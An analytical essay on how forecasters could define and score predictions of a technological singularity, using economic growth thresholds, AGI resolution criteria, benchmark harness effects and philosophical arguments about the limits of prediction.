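The economist Robin Hanson discussed an early draft of Nordhaus's paper in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog. He noted that the data contradicted four of the draft's six predictions, and that the best estimates of the elasticity were below 1. He thought other economic models could still produce a singularity, but that Nordhaus had set a good standard, and he challenged readers to find a simple model of a singularity that fits the data better.

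Hanson's challenge is fair to people who claim that a singularity is already visible in the economy, but less fair to those who expect it to start when AI systems take over AI research. On their view, economic data from before then would look normal whether or not a singularity was coming, so Nordhaus's tests can't show whether one is coming.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three possible paths for the economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. On the most modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. On the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and output grows by 15% a year. Almost all of the difference between the paths comes after 2027, so evidence of acceleration might arrive late. The small effects that economists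 have measured so far fit both the modest and the extreme path, and the paper does not assign probabilities to the paths.

The extreme path also shows a weakness in the first test. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity between tasks of only 0.5, which in Nordhaus's model would eventually make progress in computing irrelevant. Growth still reaches 15%, because AI keeps taking over tasks that only people could do before, and within a task it can replace a person completely. An elasticity estimated from 1948 to 2014 reflects what machines could do then, so it is weak evidence about an economy in which they can do far more.

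Their model also has limits that could make it understate acceleration. It assumes that physical work holds back research, so faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even on the extreme path. It also leaves out some of the feedback from research to automation, so it can't produce a singularity.

Past data still have some value despite the objection about timing. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one contributor argued that slow growth tends to persist, and that forty years of it should delay any explosion by at least twenty to forty years compared with Roodman's model of world output. That would move Roodman's median date from 2047 to between the late 2060s and the late 2080s. The contributor still gave a singularity a meaningful chance of coming soon, which seems about right because the data describe the economy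 before AI could do much.

Some indicators might move before output does. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab added real interest rates to its list because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Lenders would therefore demand higher rates before the boom arrived. In July 2026 the lab found American rates elevated but not clearly outside their historical range. However, rates also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as heavy government borrowing.

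### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Productivity growth still shows no clear break. US output per hour grew by 2.8% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz. Growth has averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as since 1947. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also found no break in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The second test therefore remains negative, although a few more years at 2.8% would start to change that.

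Capital's share of income has kept rising. Indeed Hiring Lab reported that American workers received 54.1% of business output as pay, the lowest share on record, and Quartz later reported 53.7% for the first quarter of 2026. The remaining 46.3% went to others, including owners and lenders. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, this remaining share would reach 80% in about 72 years, or around 2098. That differs from his date by about two years, after a decade of new data that includes the whole period since the release of ChatGPT.

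On the extreme path of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. They use a broader measure of the economy than Nordhaus does, so the levels aren't comparable, but the rates of decline are. Theirs is nearly four percentage points a year, about eight times the rate in Nordhaus's projection. A forecaster who wants an early test could ask whether labour's share will fall by more than three points in any single year. The predicted fall doesn't depend on Nordhaus's model. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed several kinds of growth model and found that full automation of production would sharply raise growth and lower labour's share.

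Information capital, meaning computers and similar equipment, has also grown as a share of all business equipment, but this growth mostly reversed an earlier decline. The share fell from 2000 to 2015, and by 2026 it had returned to its level in the early 2000s.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks twelve indicators and grades each for evidence of an economic transformation. In May, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. By July, six showed none, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The Lab saw nothing decisive on either date.

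The two "strong" grades should carry little weight as evidence of a trend break. The Lab compares recent figures with a forecast that stays flat at the indicator's trend value for 2010, so an indicator that was already rising before 2019 can end up far above the forecast just by continuing its trend. The Lab does this deliberately because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. It describes both indicators with strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical upward trends.

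### Which growth rate counts as a singularity

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as an increase in gross world product of more than 30% a year. Other writers prefer doubling times. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for how suddenly AI would transform the economy: whether world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The table converts these thresholds into the same units.

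| Threshold | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World output, 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| Extreme path of Korinek and colleagues | 15% | 5 years |
| Four-year doubling | 18.9% | 4 years |
| Nordhaus | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Davidson | 30% | 2.6 years |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

The differences are large enough to change a forecast's score. If AI did almost half of all cognitive work and output grew by 15% a year, most people would be astonished, but the economy would still fall short of every threshold in the table. A forecaster who expected that economy should give a low probability to 30% growth.

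If growth passes 30%, the line for world output on a log plot must have become steeper, but the threshold doesn't show when the line bent or how sharply. Davidson's definition would be satisfied if growth rose from 3% by one percentage point a year, passing 30% after 28 years without a corner anywhere, or if it jumped from 3% to 31% in one year, which would make an obvious corner. A one-year doubling of output is also a threshold for the level of growth, only a much higher one.

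Christiano's four-year condition does describe the bend. If output doubles over four years and later doubles over one year, growth rose in stages and people had some time to react. If the one-year doubling comes first, the bend was sharp. Growth can count as gradual by this test even if it is heading for infinity. On the simplest hyperbola, output doubles between eight and four years before the date when it becomes infinite, and the first one-year doubling starts only two years before that date.

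A judge needs to know what "before" means. Suppose world output grows by 3% a year until 2040 and then doubles by 2041. Output in 2041 is also more than twice its 2037 level, so a four-year doubling ends in the same year as the one-year doubling. If the judge accepts that four-year doubling as coming first, even this abrupt jump counts as gradual. The rules should require the four-year period to end before the one-year period begins.

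A recovery from a disaster can also produce a high growth rate. If a war or pandemic cut world output by a quarter, output would have to grow 33% to return to its old level. Measuring growth from the previous peak in output avoids counting such a recovery as acceleration.

Lower thresholds would allow an ordinary boom to be mistaken for a singularity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares Kurzweil's expectations of faster growth with the US record. It finds growth above 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Growth in those years was unrelated to the change Kurzweil had predicted.

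### Past changes in the growth rate

World output has never grown by 30% in a year. In 2000, Hanson gave the best-known argument for expecting that it will. He described the world economy as having passed through a sequence of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the last. By his estimates, output doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed and every fifteen years under industry. Growth therefore became 250 times as fast with the first change and 60 times as fast with the second. If it sped up by a similar factor again, world output would double every three weeks to three months.

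Hanson's account supports trend breaks rather than a smoothly accelerating curve. He describes growth within each mode as steady, so extending the trend from the farming era would have given accurate forecasts for thousands of years, until the next mode began and they became badly wrong.

The case rests on only two changes, too few to establish a reliable pattern. Roodman also fitted much of the same history with a single accelerating equation that has no separate modes. Hanson's sequence is a good reason not to give 30% growth a probability of zero, but it doesn't show when such growth would happen, and it is too little evidence to forecast that output will double in weeks.

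The change to industry is the better documented of the two, but economic historians still disagree about when it happened. Walt Rostow put Britain's "take-off" between 1783 and 1802. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 estimates supported his dates, with British growth rising from about 0.7% a year before 1780 to about 2.1% in the two decades after. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts recalculated the second figure as 1.3%, which turned the sharp bend into a gradual one. More recently, Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson concluded that productivity in England began to grow around 1600 and sped up around 1810. Angus Maddison dated the start of fast growth for the world as a whole to 1820.

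These dates span more than two centuries. They differ partly because the studies measure different things, such as total output or productivity, but Deane and Cole estimated the same quantity for the same country as Crafts did. Someone judging a 1750 forecast that British growth would bend sharply before 1800 would have called it right using Deane and Cole's 1962 estimates, and might well have called it wrong using Crafts's 1985 estimates.

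Historians would agree much more easily on whether growth had passed some level by a certain date than on when the curve bent. They agree that the British economy was growing much faster by 1850 than in 1700. Revisions to the historical data can therefore change the answer to a question about a bend without changing the answer to one about a level, provided that the level is far above anything in the earlier record.

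### A question about world output

A forecaster who wants to score "the singularity will happen before 2045" as a claim about the economy could ask:

*Will gross world product in any calendar year from 2027 to 2044 be at least 30% higher than in every earlier year? The question resolves by the World Bank's figures for world output at constant prices and purchasing power parity. For each year, the judge compares all the figures in the table as it stands on December 31 two years later and ignores any revisions after that. If the World Bank no longer publishes the series, the judge uses the International Monetary Fund's estimate of world growth. If neither exists, a panel of three economists, chosen before the question opens, decides from the best evidence available.*

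The two-year wait allows time for the largest revisions to the growth figures. Later revisions could change the result only if growth were very close to 30%. The panel is included because a transformation disruptive enough to count as a singularity might also stop the statistics from being produced. If the question were voided in that case, forecasters would not be scored on one of the outcomes they were trying to predict.

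Asking the same question with thresholds of 10% and 100% would show how large an acceleration each forecaster expects. To learn how sudden they expect it to be, we could also ask whether a four-year doubling will end before the first one-year doubling begins.

"The singularity will happen by year X" is a proper forecast if "singularity" means world output growing by 30% in a single year. Every term is then defined, and an organisation with no stake in AI publishes the growth figures. The forecast is much less useful as a warning, since growth could look ordinary until two or three years before it reached the threshold. The threshold could also remain unmet in 2045 even if AI had changed the economy almost beyond recognition, because growth might never have exceeded 15% a year.

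## Writing a question about the invention of general AI

World output might never grow by 30% in a year, even if machines did most office work. Many forecasters therefore ask about an invention instead of a bend in a curve. They write down what a general AI would have to be able to do and ask when somebody will build one. Recent median answers range from 2027 to 2050.

### Why the invention needs no bend

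Sandberg's linear takeover model, in which machines improve steadily past a fixed human level, gives a date without any acceleration. If X is the human level, a the machines' starting level and b their gain per year, the number of years until they catch up is

t = (X − a)/b

Suppose people's abilities lie between 95 and 105 on some scale, and machines start at 20 and gain 2 points a year. Machines enter the human range after 37.5 years and overtake the cleverest person five years later, still gaining 2 points a year. By then their percentage growth has slowed from 10% a year to about 2%, so their curve on a log plot is flatter than it was at the start.

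The arrival of general AI therefore wouldn't show that progress had sped up. A speed-up also wouldn't show that general AI was close, since the growth rate can double while machines are still far below human level.

Forecasters seem to distinguish the invention of general AI from the Singularity. In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was that world output would be growing by 7.4% a year five years after general AI arrives. That is twice the average for 2000 to 2019 but a quarter of the 30% threshold. Only 35 people had answered, so this is weak evidence. A larger group of 357 expected a gap of 28 months between a weak form of general AI and the first superintelligence, with the middle half of the forecast running from about eight months to almost ten years. Someone who expects a sudden jump should forecast that gap, because the date of the invention doesn't show how long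 it will be.

The model's weak point is that it uses a single scale. Machines overtook people at arithmetic decades ago and at other kinds of work much later, so there are many crossings. Suppose machines overtake people at one kind of intellectual work after another, at a steady pace from 2020 to 2060. They would be ahead at half of it in 2040, 90% in 2056 and all of it in 2060. A question about general AI would therefore resolve twenty years earlier if its author required half of the work rather than all of it.

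### Four questions and their judges

Metaculus has two long-running questions on the subject. The original version of the easier one, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, calls a system that meets its criteria "an artificial general intelligence". Metaculus now calls such a system "weakly general". The full rules for the harder question appear in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on the forecasting site Manifold. Both questions require one unified system to pass every test.

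The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments), uses a panel instead of a list of tests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts from April and May 2026. In a 2023 survey for AI Impacts, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart asked 2,778 AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence".

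| Question | What counts | Who decides | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | A Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, school-leavers' mathematics and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles it; the question's author and two AI experts vote on disputes | September 2027 |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | A two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assembly of a model Ferrari, exam questions in many subjects, and programming problems | A demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by the author and two AI experts, whichever comes first | November 2030 |
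| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | More than half of the institute's panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Nobody | 2047 |

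A 2026 repeat of the AI Impacts survey reportedly moved its median to an earlier date, 2042. The survey question can be used to learn what researchers believe, but nobody will score their answers because it has no judge to decide whether the event has happened.

These definitions test different abilities, so a system could meet one and fail another. A system that did all office work superbly but couldn't control a robot would satisfy the institute's panel and fail the model-car test. A system could also pass all four of Metaculus's harder tests and still be worse than a good accountant at accounting.

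### Where the spread comes from

The effect of a definition is easiest to see when similar people answer two questions at about the same time. On Metaculus, the two medians are just over three years apart. The AI Impacts survey asked when machines would be able to do every task and also when they would be able to do every occupation. The median for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, so most of this gap can't come from a real difference in difficulty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that the researchers surveyed may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions.

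Conditioning accounts for several more years. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100, and their median of 2050 assumes that this happens. An unconditional probability of 50% therefore corresponds to a conditional probability of 62.5% (50/80), which is halfway between the conditional median and the upper quartile of 2065. This puts the unconditional median at about 2057, although combining medians in this way is only approximate. The AI Impacts date is also conditional, because researchers were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

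The choice of respondents matters less than people tend to assume, at least within one survey. The institute's superforecasters gave a conditional median of 2047, three years earlier than the experts' median. Under identical rules, Manifold's traders put the first general AI in 2036, compared with 2030 on Metaculus. But Manifold's figure is an average, which a few traders who expect the event near 2100 can raise without affecting the median.

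That leaves about 27 years between Metaculus's harder question and the institute's adjusted date. Part of the gap must come from the word "every" in the institute's definition, since the slowest occupation determines the date. Part may come from who chooses to answer questions on Metaculus. The two groups also answered at different times, and the medians move quickly. In June 2026, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI was June 2028, and by late October it had moved nearly ten months earlier. The date for the harder question moved from 2032 to 2030 between the middle of the year and October. A survey that asked one group both questions on the same day could separate these causes.

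### How criteria go wrong

The easier Metaculus question requires an AI to pass the kind of Turing test that would have earned it a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. The contest stopped running, and in 2025 Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (Metaculus, 2021), as "Ambiguous". The easier question remains open because a judge can still imagine a test "of the type" the prize used, but the judge now has to decide how hard that test would have been.

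Another of its conditions is that the training data must contain fewer than ten copies of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. That may have seemed reasonable in 2020. Developers now train on a large part of the internet, which contains far more than ten copies, and outsiders can't inspect the data they used. A system could answer every question correctly and still technically fail this condition.

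The harder question requires an average of 90%, and at least 75% in every subject, on MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice exams. Leading models had passed the 90% average by 2024, when they still could not run an office unsupervised. But the 75% rule might exclude a system that answered every question correctly, because the answer key may be unreliable. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked, so even a system with perfect knowledge of virology might score below 75% in that subject.

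Some forecasters doubt that passing all four tests would be enough. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the harder question won't deserve to be called AGI. Very few people have traded in that market, and its creator alone will decide the answer, so the figure is little better evidence than an informal poll.

Forecasters also now seem to be predicting the judges' decisions as much as the progress of AI. Metaculus dates the event from the first public description of the winning system, even if the judges accept that system much later. In late October 2026, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was September 23, 2026, a month in the past. Taken at face value, this means the forecasters thought there was a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system already existed. Some of them may not have updated their forecasts,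 but it is hard to date an event that people can't recognise when it happens.

### One model, two scores

A test's result can also depend on its set-up. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. Software called a harness passes information between the game and the model, and determines what the model remembers from one move to the next.

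ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the model, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. Based on these results, the answer to "Will an AI system reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027?" would be no with the Standard harness and yes with the Provider Adapter harness.

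Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

OpenAI had already shown how much the harness matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, reported that Sol scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claimed 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Strands Agents was testing its own product, so its figure deserves less trust than ARC Prize's.

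Either harness is a reasonable choice. The Standard one treats every developer's model alike, which matters for comparing models. But people remember their reasoning between moves, and customers buy a model together with the software around it. A question about "an AI system" should therefore use the full system, provided that nobody has built knowledge of the test into the harness. Whoever writes the question must choose the harness before the scores come out.

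Neither score settles whether Astra is a general AI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom OpenAI quoted in its launch post, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested, but the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of general intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for general AI because it is general.

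Walsh's objection is hard to answer, but a set of tests can avoid it. Vaguer definitions are a bigger problem. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepted that the first of four stages had begun, in which an AI system works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Such a system hardly seems general, and it wouldn't come close to meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

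Asking only what companies announce may not avoid the whole argument. Metaculus's *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved as "No" without apparent difficulty. The same question about 2026 would be much harder to judge, because Brockman gave a personal belief and declined to apply the definition. His remark wouldn't settle Metaculus's harder question either, since that one requires the developers to claim that a system can meet the listed criteria.

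### The record of AI predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years after the prediction date. Experts contradicted one another, and their forecasts resembled both those of non-experts and earlier forecasts that had already failed.

AI Impacts later found that the comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had read a column as identifying experts when it recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. They accepted the correction, so their paper isn't evidence that expertise is useless here. The correction doesn't change how much the predictions disagree, and if 95 people give widely different dates for one event, most of them must be wrong.

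It also matters whether the date keeps receding. If forecasters always expected general AI to be the same number of years away, the Metaculus medians would move a year later every year. On October 30, 2025, the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) showed a median about two years ahead, and the harder question's median was seven and a half years ahead. A year later, the medians were ten months and four years ahead. The dates have stopped receding, though forecasters can agree on a nearer date and still be wrong.

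Since 2012, forecasters have also built up a record on shorter-term questions. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus's community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207, a little better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Recent forecasts that were wrong have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI's benchmark scores outpaced most forecasters' short-term expectations. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

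These errors suggest that the institute's date of 2050 may be too late. They don't show by how much, because the institute's definition covers every non-physical occupation, while the benchmarks cover mainly programming. I. J. Good made the opposite mistake when he expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

### Checklists against panels

A checklist lets everyone see the standard in advance, and nobody can quietly raise or lower it afterwards. However, its author must guess which tests will still be meaningful years later. A panel can ignore a test that has become too easy, but its members may change their idea of general AI as machines improve, and some may work for the companies whose systems they judge.

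METR (2025) offers some evidence on which signals forecasters trust, though not on whether those signals are reliable. Experts and superforecasters considered what would make them expect AI progress to become three times as fast. Both groups agreed that AI beating people at the day-long tasks in one research benchmark wouldn't tell them much, because many already expected it by 2027. Experts said they would consider the threefold speed-up more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters disagreed.

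Questions put to panels also need careful wording. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* survey, criticises a different question, in which the institute asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each of several scenarios. If a respondent thinks rapid progress has a 51% chance and that everyone will recognise it if it comes, the most likely result is that 100% of panelists choose rapid progress, but the expected share is 51%. A reader can't tell whether an answer gives the most likely share or the expected one.

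The institute's AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. The result still depends on who is on the panel in 2050 and which definition each panelist uses. The main definition sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote on the same page describes AGI as beating the top human performance on most tasks.

At the other extreme, a question can rely on a single judge. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament that included a question about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. This kind of question can be resolved clearly, but only while the judge is alive and willing to answer.

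The best arrangement is probably a fixed standard applied by a panel. The panel would choose new tasks each year so nobody could train on them, but it would not be allowed to decide what "general" means.

### A test of paid work

A forecaster could put that arrangement into a question such as this:

*Will an AI system match human professionals at computer-based work before January 1, 2031? Nine people with no financial stake in an AI company, named before the question opens, run a test every year from 2027 to 2030. They choose 20 occupations that people can practise entirely at a computer, and 20 unpublished projects from each that experienced professionals have already completed for pay. The AI system receives the same instructions and materials, gets no human help and may cost no more than the professional did. For each project, a specialist who doesn't know which result is which picks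 the better one. The system passes if it wins at least 200 of the 400 comparisons, including at least 5 of the 20 in every occupation. A "system" is one model with one harness, and its developer must fix both before the panel chooses the projects. If the panel fails to run the test in any year and no system has passed, the question is void.*

Two equally good professionals would each win about half of such comparisons, so 200 wins represent parity. Requiring parity in every occupation as well would be a bad mistake, because a system exactly as good as the professionals has a 59% chance of winning at least 10 comparisons out of 20 in one occupation, but only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of doing so in all 20 occupations. The lower bar of 5 wins still excludes a system that is hopeless at one occupation, and a system that wins 60% of the time would almost never miss it by bad luck. A system that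 would win only 45% of comparisons in the long run has a 2% to 3% chance of reaching 200 wins.

Passing would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because the test covers only 20 occupations and a project with written instructions leaves out much of what people do at work, such as managing colleagues. The question can resolve whether or not anyone calls the winning system AGI.

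The invention of general AI is the easiest to score of the common meanings of "singularity" among forecasters, if the question's author fixes the tasks, the harness and the judges in advance. A forecaster who gets the date right has predicted when machines would reach a chosen level, but needs a separate forecast to show that progress sped up.

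## Forecasting social disruption and the end of predictability

Vinge thought that once a machine surpassed human intelligence, people would no longer be able to predict what came next. He called this a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He believed science-fiction writers had noticed it first. They had once set stories millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable quite soon.

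In this reading, the "singularity" is the prediction horizon, the point beyond which forecasts fail. People routinely predict that forecasts will fail, though doing so may seem contradictory. Meteorologists, for example, know well in advance that a forecast for one particular day next month will be hardly better than the seasonal average.

### The date and the aftermath

Vinge predicted that the Singularity would occur between 2005 and 2030, and in the same essay he said our models would fail once it did. The two claims are consistent because forecasting the date requires predicting only what happens before the Singularity, while the old models still work, and not what happens after it.

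An event's effects can also be predictable when its timing is not. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* imagines a nuclear bomb wired to a random trigger, so that nobody can say when it will explode but everyone knows the result will be devastating. It also considers the date of the singularity unpredictable, because software improves irregularly, one breakthrough can unlock many others, and progress depends on a stable society. These are good reasons to give a wide range of dates, but they are practical difficulties, whereas the aftermath is unpredictable by definition.

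One version of the prediction horizon does rule out a date. Dvorsky (2008), in *The Singularity is not what you think*, defines the singularity as "a blind-spot in our predictive thinking" and denies that it is a definable event. Dvorsky expects people to see more clearly as they get closer, and to replace the word with a description of what they see. A singularity of this kind recedes as we approach it and never arrives, so a forecast of "before 2045" can't be checked against any event.

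Taken literally, the claim that nothing can be predicted after the singularity refutes itself, because it is a prediction about that time. Vinge did not hold this view. He discussed human extinction as one possibility and expected machines of roughly human intelligence to still have uses. In *Singularity*, a mailing-list post, Vinge (1998) said only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", and ranked several scenarios by likelihood. Hanson (1998), in the same discussion, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". In a 2005 talk, Vinge again described the aftermath as less predictable than that of earlier advances. This claim about degree is more plausible, but a forecaster still has to decide how much less predictable the world has to become.

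### Bostrom's objection

Nick Bostrom thought that even a superintelligence might be fairly predictable. In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), he separated three claims: Verticality (extremely rapid progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He asked whether a singularity would have occurred if the first two were true and the third false. He called this a purely verbal question, but a judge would have to answer it before scoring a forecast.

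Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several such agents competed, economics would predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it and enough power to arrange the world to fit them. He thought that only a few sets of values were likely and that each would lead to its own end state, so the future had a small number of possible "tracks".

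This argument holds only if the makers give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake. The forecaster also has to know which path the world will take. Transpolitica quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 that prediction becomes impossible at a watershed, where an imperceptible push decides which of two valleys we descend into. Bostrom may have described the possible paths correctly, but that doesn't make it easier to predict which one the world will take.

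We may be able to predict what a superintelligence will achieve even if, as Vinge could also reply, it would reach its goals by means we can't imagine. Someone who plays chess against a champion can predict the result without predicting the moves. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), one participant noted that even ants can predict some of what humans do. Hanson thought humans are much better placed than animals to make such predictions, because we can reason abstractly about minds unlike our own. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly.

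Bostrom's objection refutes the claim that the Singularity's aftermath is totally unpredictable, but it doesn't refute Vinge's milder claim. Bostrom added that if the aftermath were truly unknowable, nobody would have a reason to try to improve it. That would be discouraging, but it isn't evidence that the aftermath is knowable. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom takes the more balanced position that predictions about technology and society are notoriously unreliable, but giving up on prediction altogether is misguided.

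### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper doubted that anyone could forecast history, for reasons that don't depend on superhuman machines. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational methods what people will discover, because anyone who knew a future discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

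Popper's argument threatens the date of the singularity as well as the aftermath, since both may depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* finds a flaw in the middle step of Popper's argument. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge we don't have now. This definition implies that we don't have such knowledge now, but not that there will be any, or that we can't predict what people will come to accept as knowledge. The article compares this to a teacher who tells a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. It also mentions people in the early twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to build it. Forecasting a date for general AI likewise requires only a rough idea of the technology.

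Popper could answer that discoveries have repeatedly surprised people, whether or not his logical argument holds. Mises Wire accepts this and expects more surprises. But past surprises are a reason to assign modest probabilities, not to give up forecasting. Popper limited his conclusion to developments "influenced by the growth of our knowledge", and allowed predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions.

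His other argument is a stronger objection to the usual forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished a conditional prediction ("if X happens, Y will follow") from an unconditional prophecy ("Y will happen"). Scientists can turn a prediction into a prophecy only when they know its conditions hold, and over long periods this works only in systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is such a system, but human society isn't. A trend is also not a law, because it can stop when the conditions behind it change. This applies directly to Vinge's dates, which he based largely on the trend in computer hardware.

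Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* applies this criticism to Kurzweil. Perone objects to treating Kurzweil's predictions as science, not to making them. Forecasting with probabilities and scoring them against what happens largely answers this objection. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance doesn't claim to have found a law of history, and the results of many such forecasts show how far to trust the next one.

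Popper's distinction also offers a way to forecast past the horizon. The Metaculus forecast of economic growth five years after general AI arrives is a conditional prediction about a world that Vinge thought we could know little about in advance. The forecast may be badly wrong, but a judge will be able to determine whether it was.

### Whether the future was ever predictable

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, objected that unpredictability is nothing new. If a singularity is a point past which we can't predict, then the stock market is a permanent singularity, and so is most of the weather. Social changes have also surprised people before; few in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution of the next two decades.

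One reader replied that we can predict much about markets and the weather. Nobody knows next year's share prices, but investors have a fair idea of the average long-term return and know that extreme swings are fairly common. Scientists disagree about whether the climate will warm by one degree or five, but they rule out a thousand. By contrast, we might not know whether people or a stock market would still exist after the event Vinge described.

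This answer works well for the weather, where the details are unpredictable but the averages are not. It works less well for the sexual revolution, which changed averages such as the typical age at marriage. Society seems to have crossed partial horizons before. Hanson also saw the future fading into "a fog of possibilities", with no sharp horizon. Anyone who wants to date the horizon therefore has to decide how unpredictable the future must be to count as beyond it.

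### Measuring a fall in accuracy

One way to detect the end of predictability is to track how well people forecast over a fixed time range, say one year. If our models stop working, accuracy should fall and stay low.

Suppose that every January a panel assigns probabilities to 100 events, such as a rise in unemployment in a given country by December. To keep the arithmetic simple, the panel gives every event the same probability. The table shows the average Brier score (lower is better).

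| Stage | Probability given | Share of events that happen | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models work | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| The models fail and the panel doesn't notice | 80% | 50% | 0.34 |
| The panel notices | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The panel does worse in the second row than it would by answering 50% every time. Its score improves in the third row, although the world is no easier to predict. The lasting sign of a horizon is therefore a score that stays near 0.25, which anyone can get by always answering 50%.

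With 100 independent events, chance would typically move the first score by about 0.024, so a rise from 0.16 to 0.25 would be hard to attribute to chance. But events in the same year are not independent, since a pandemic can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. A judge should therefore wait for several bad years in a row before drawing a conclusion.

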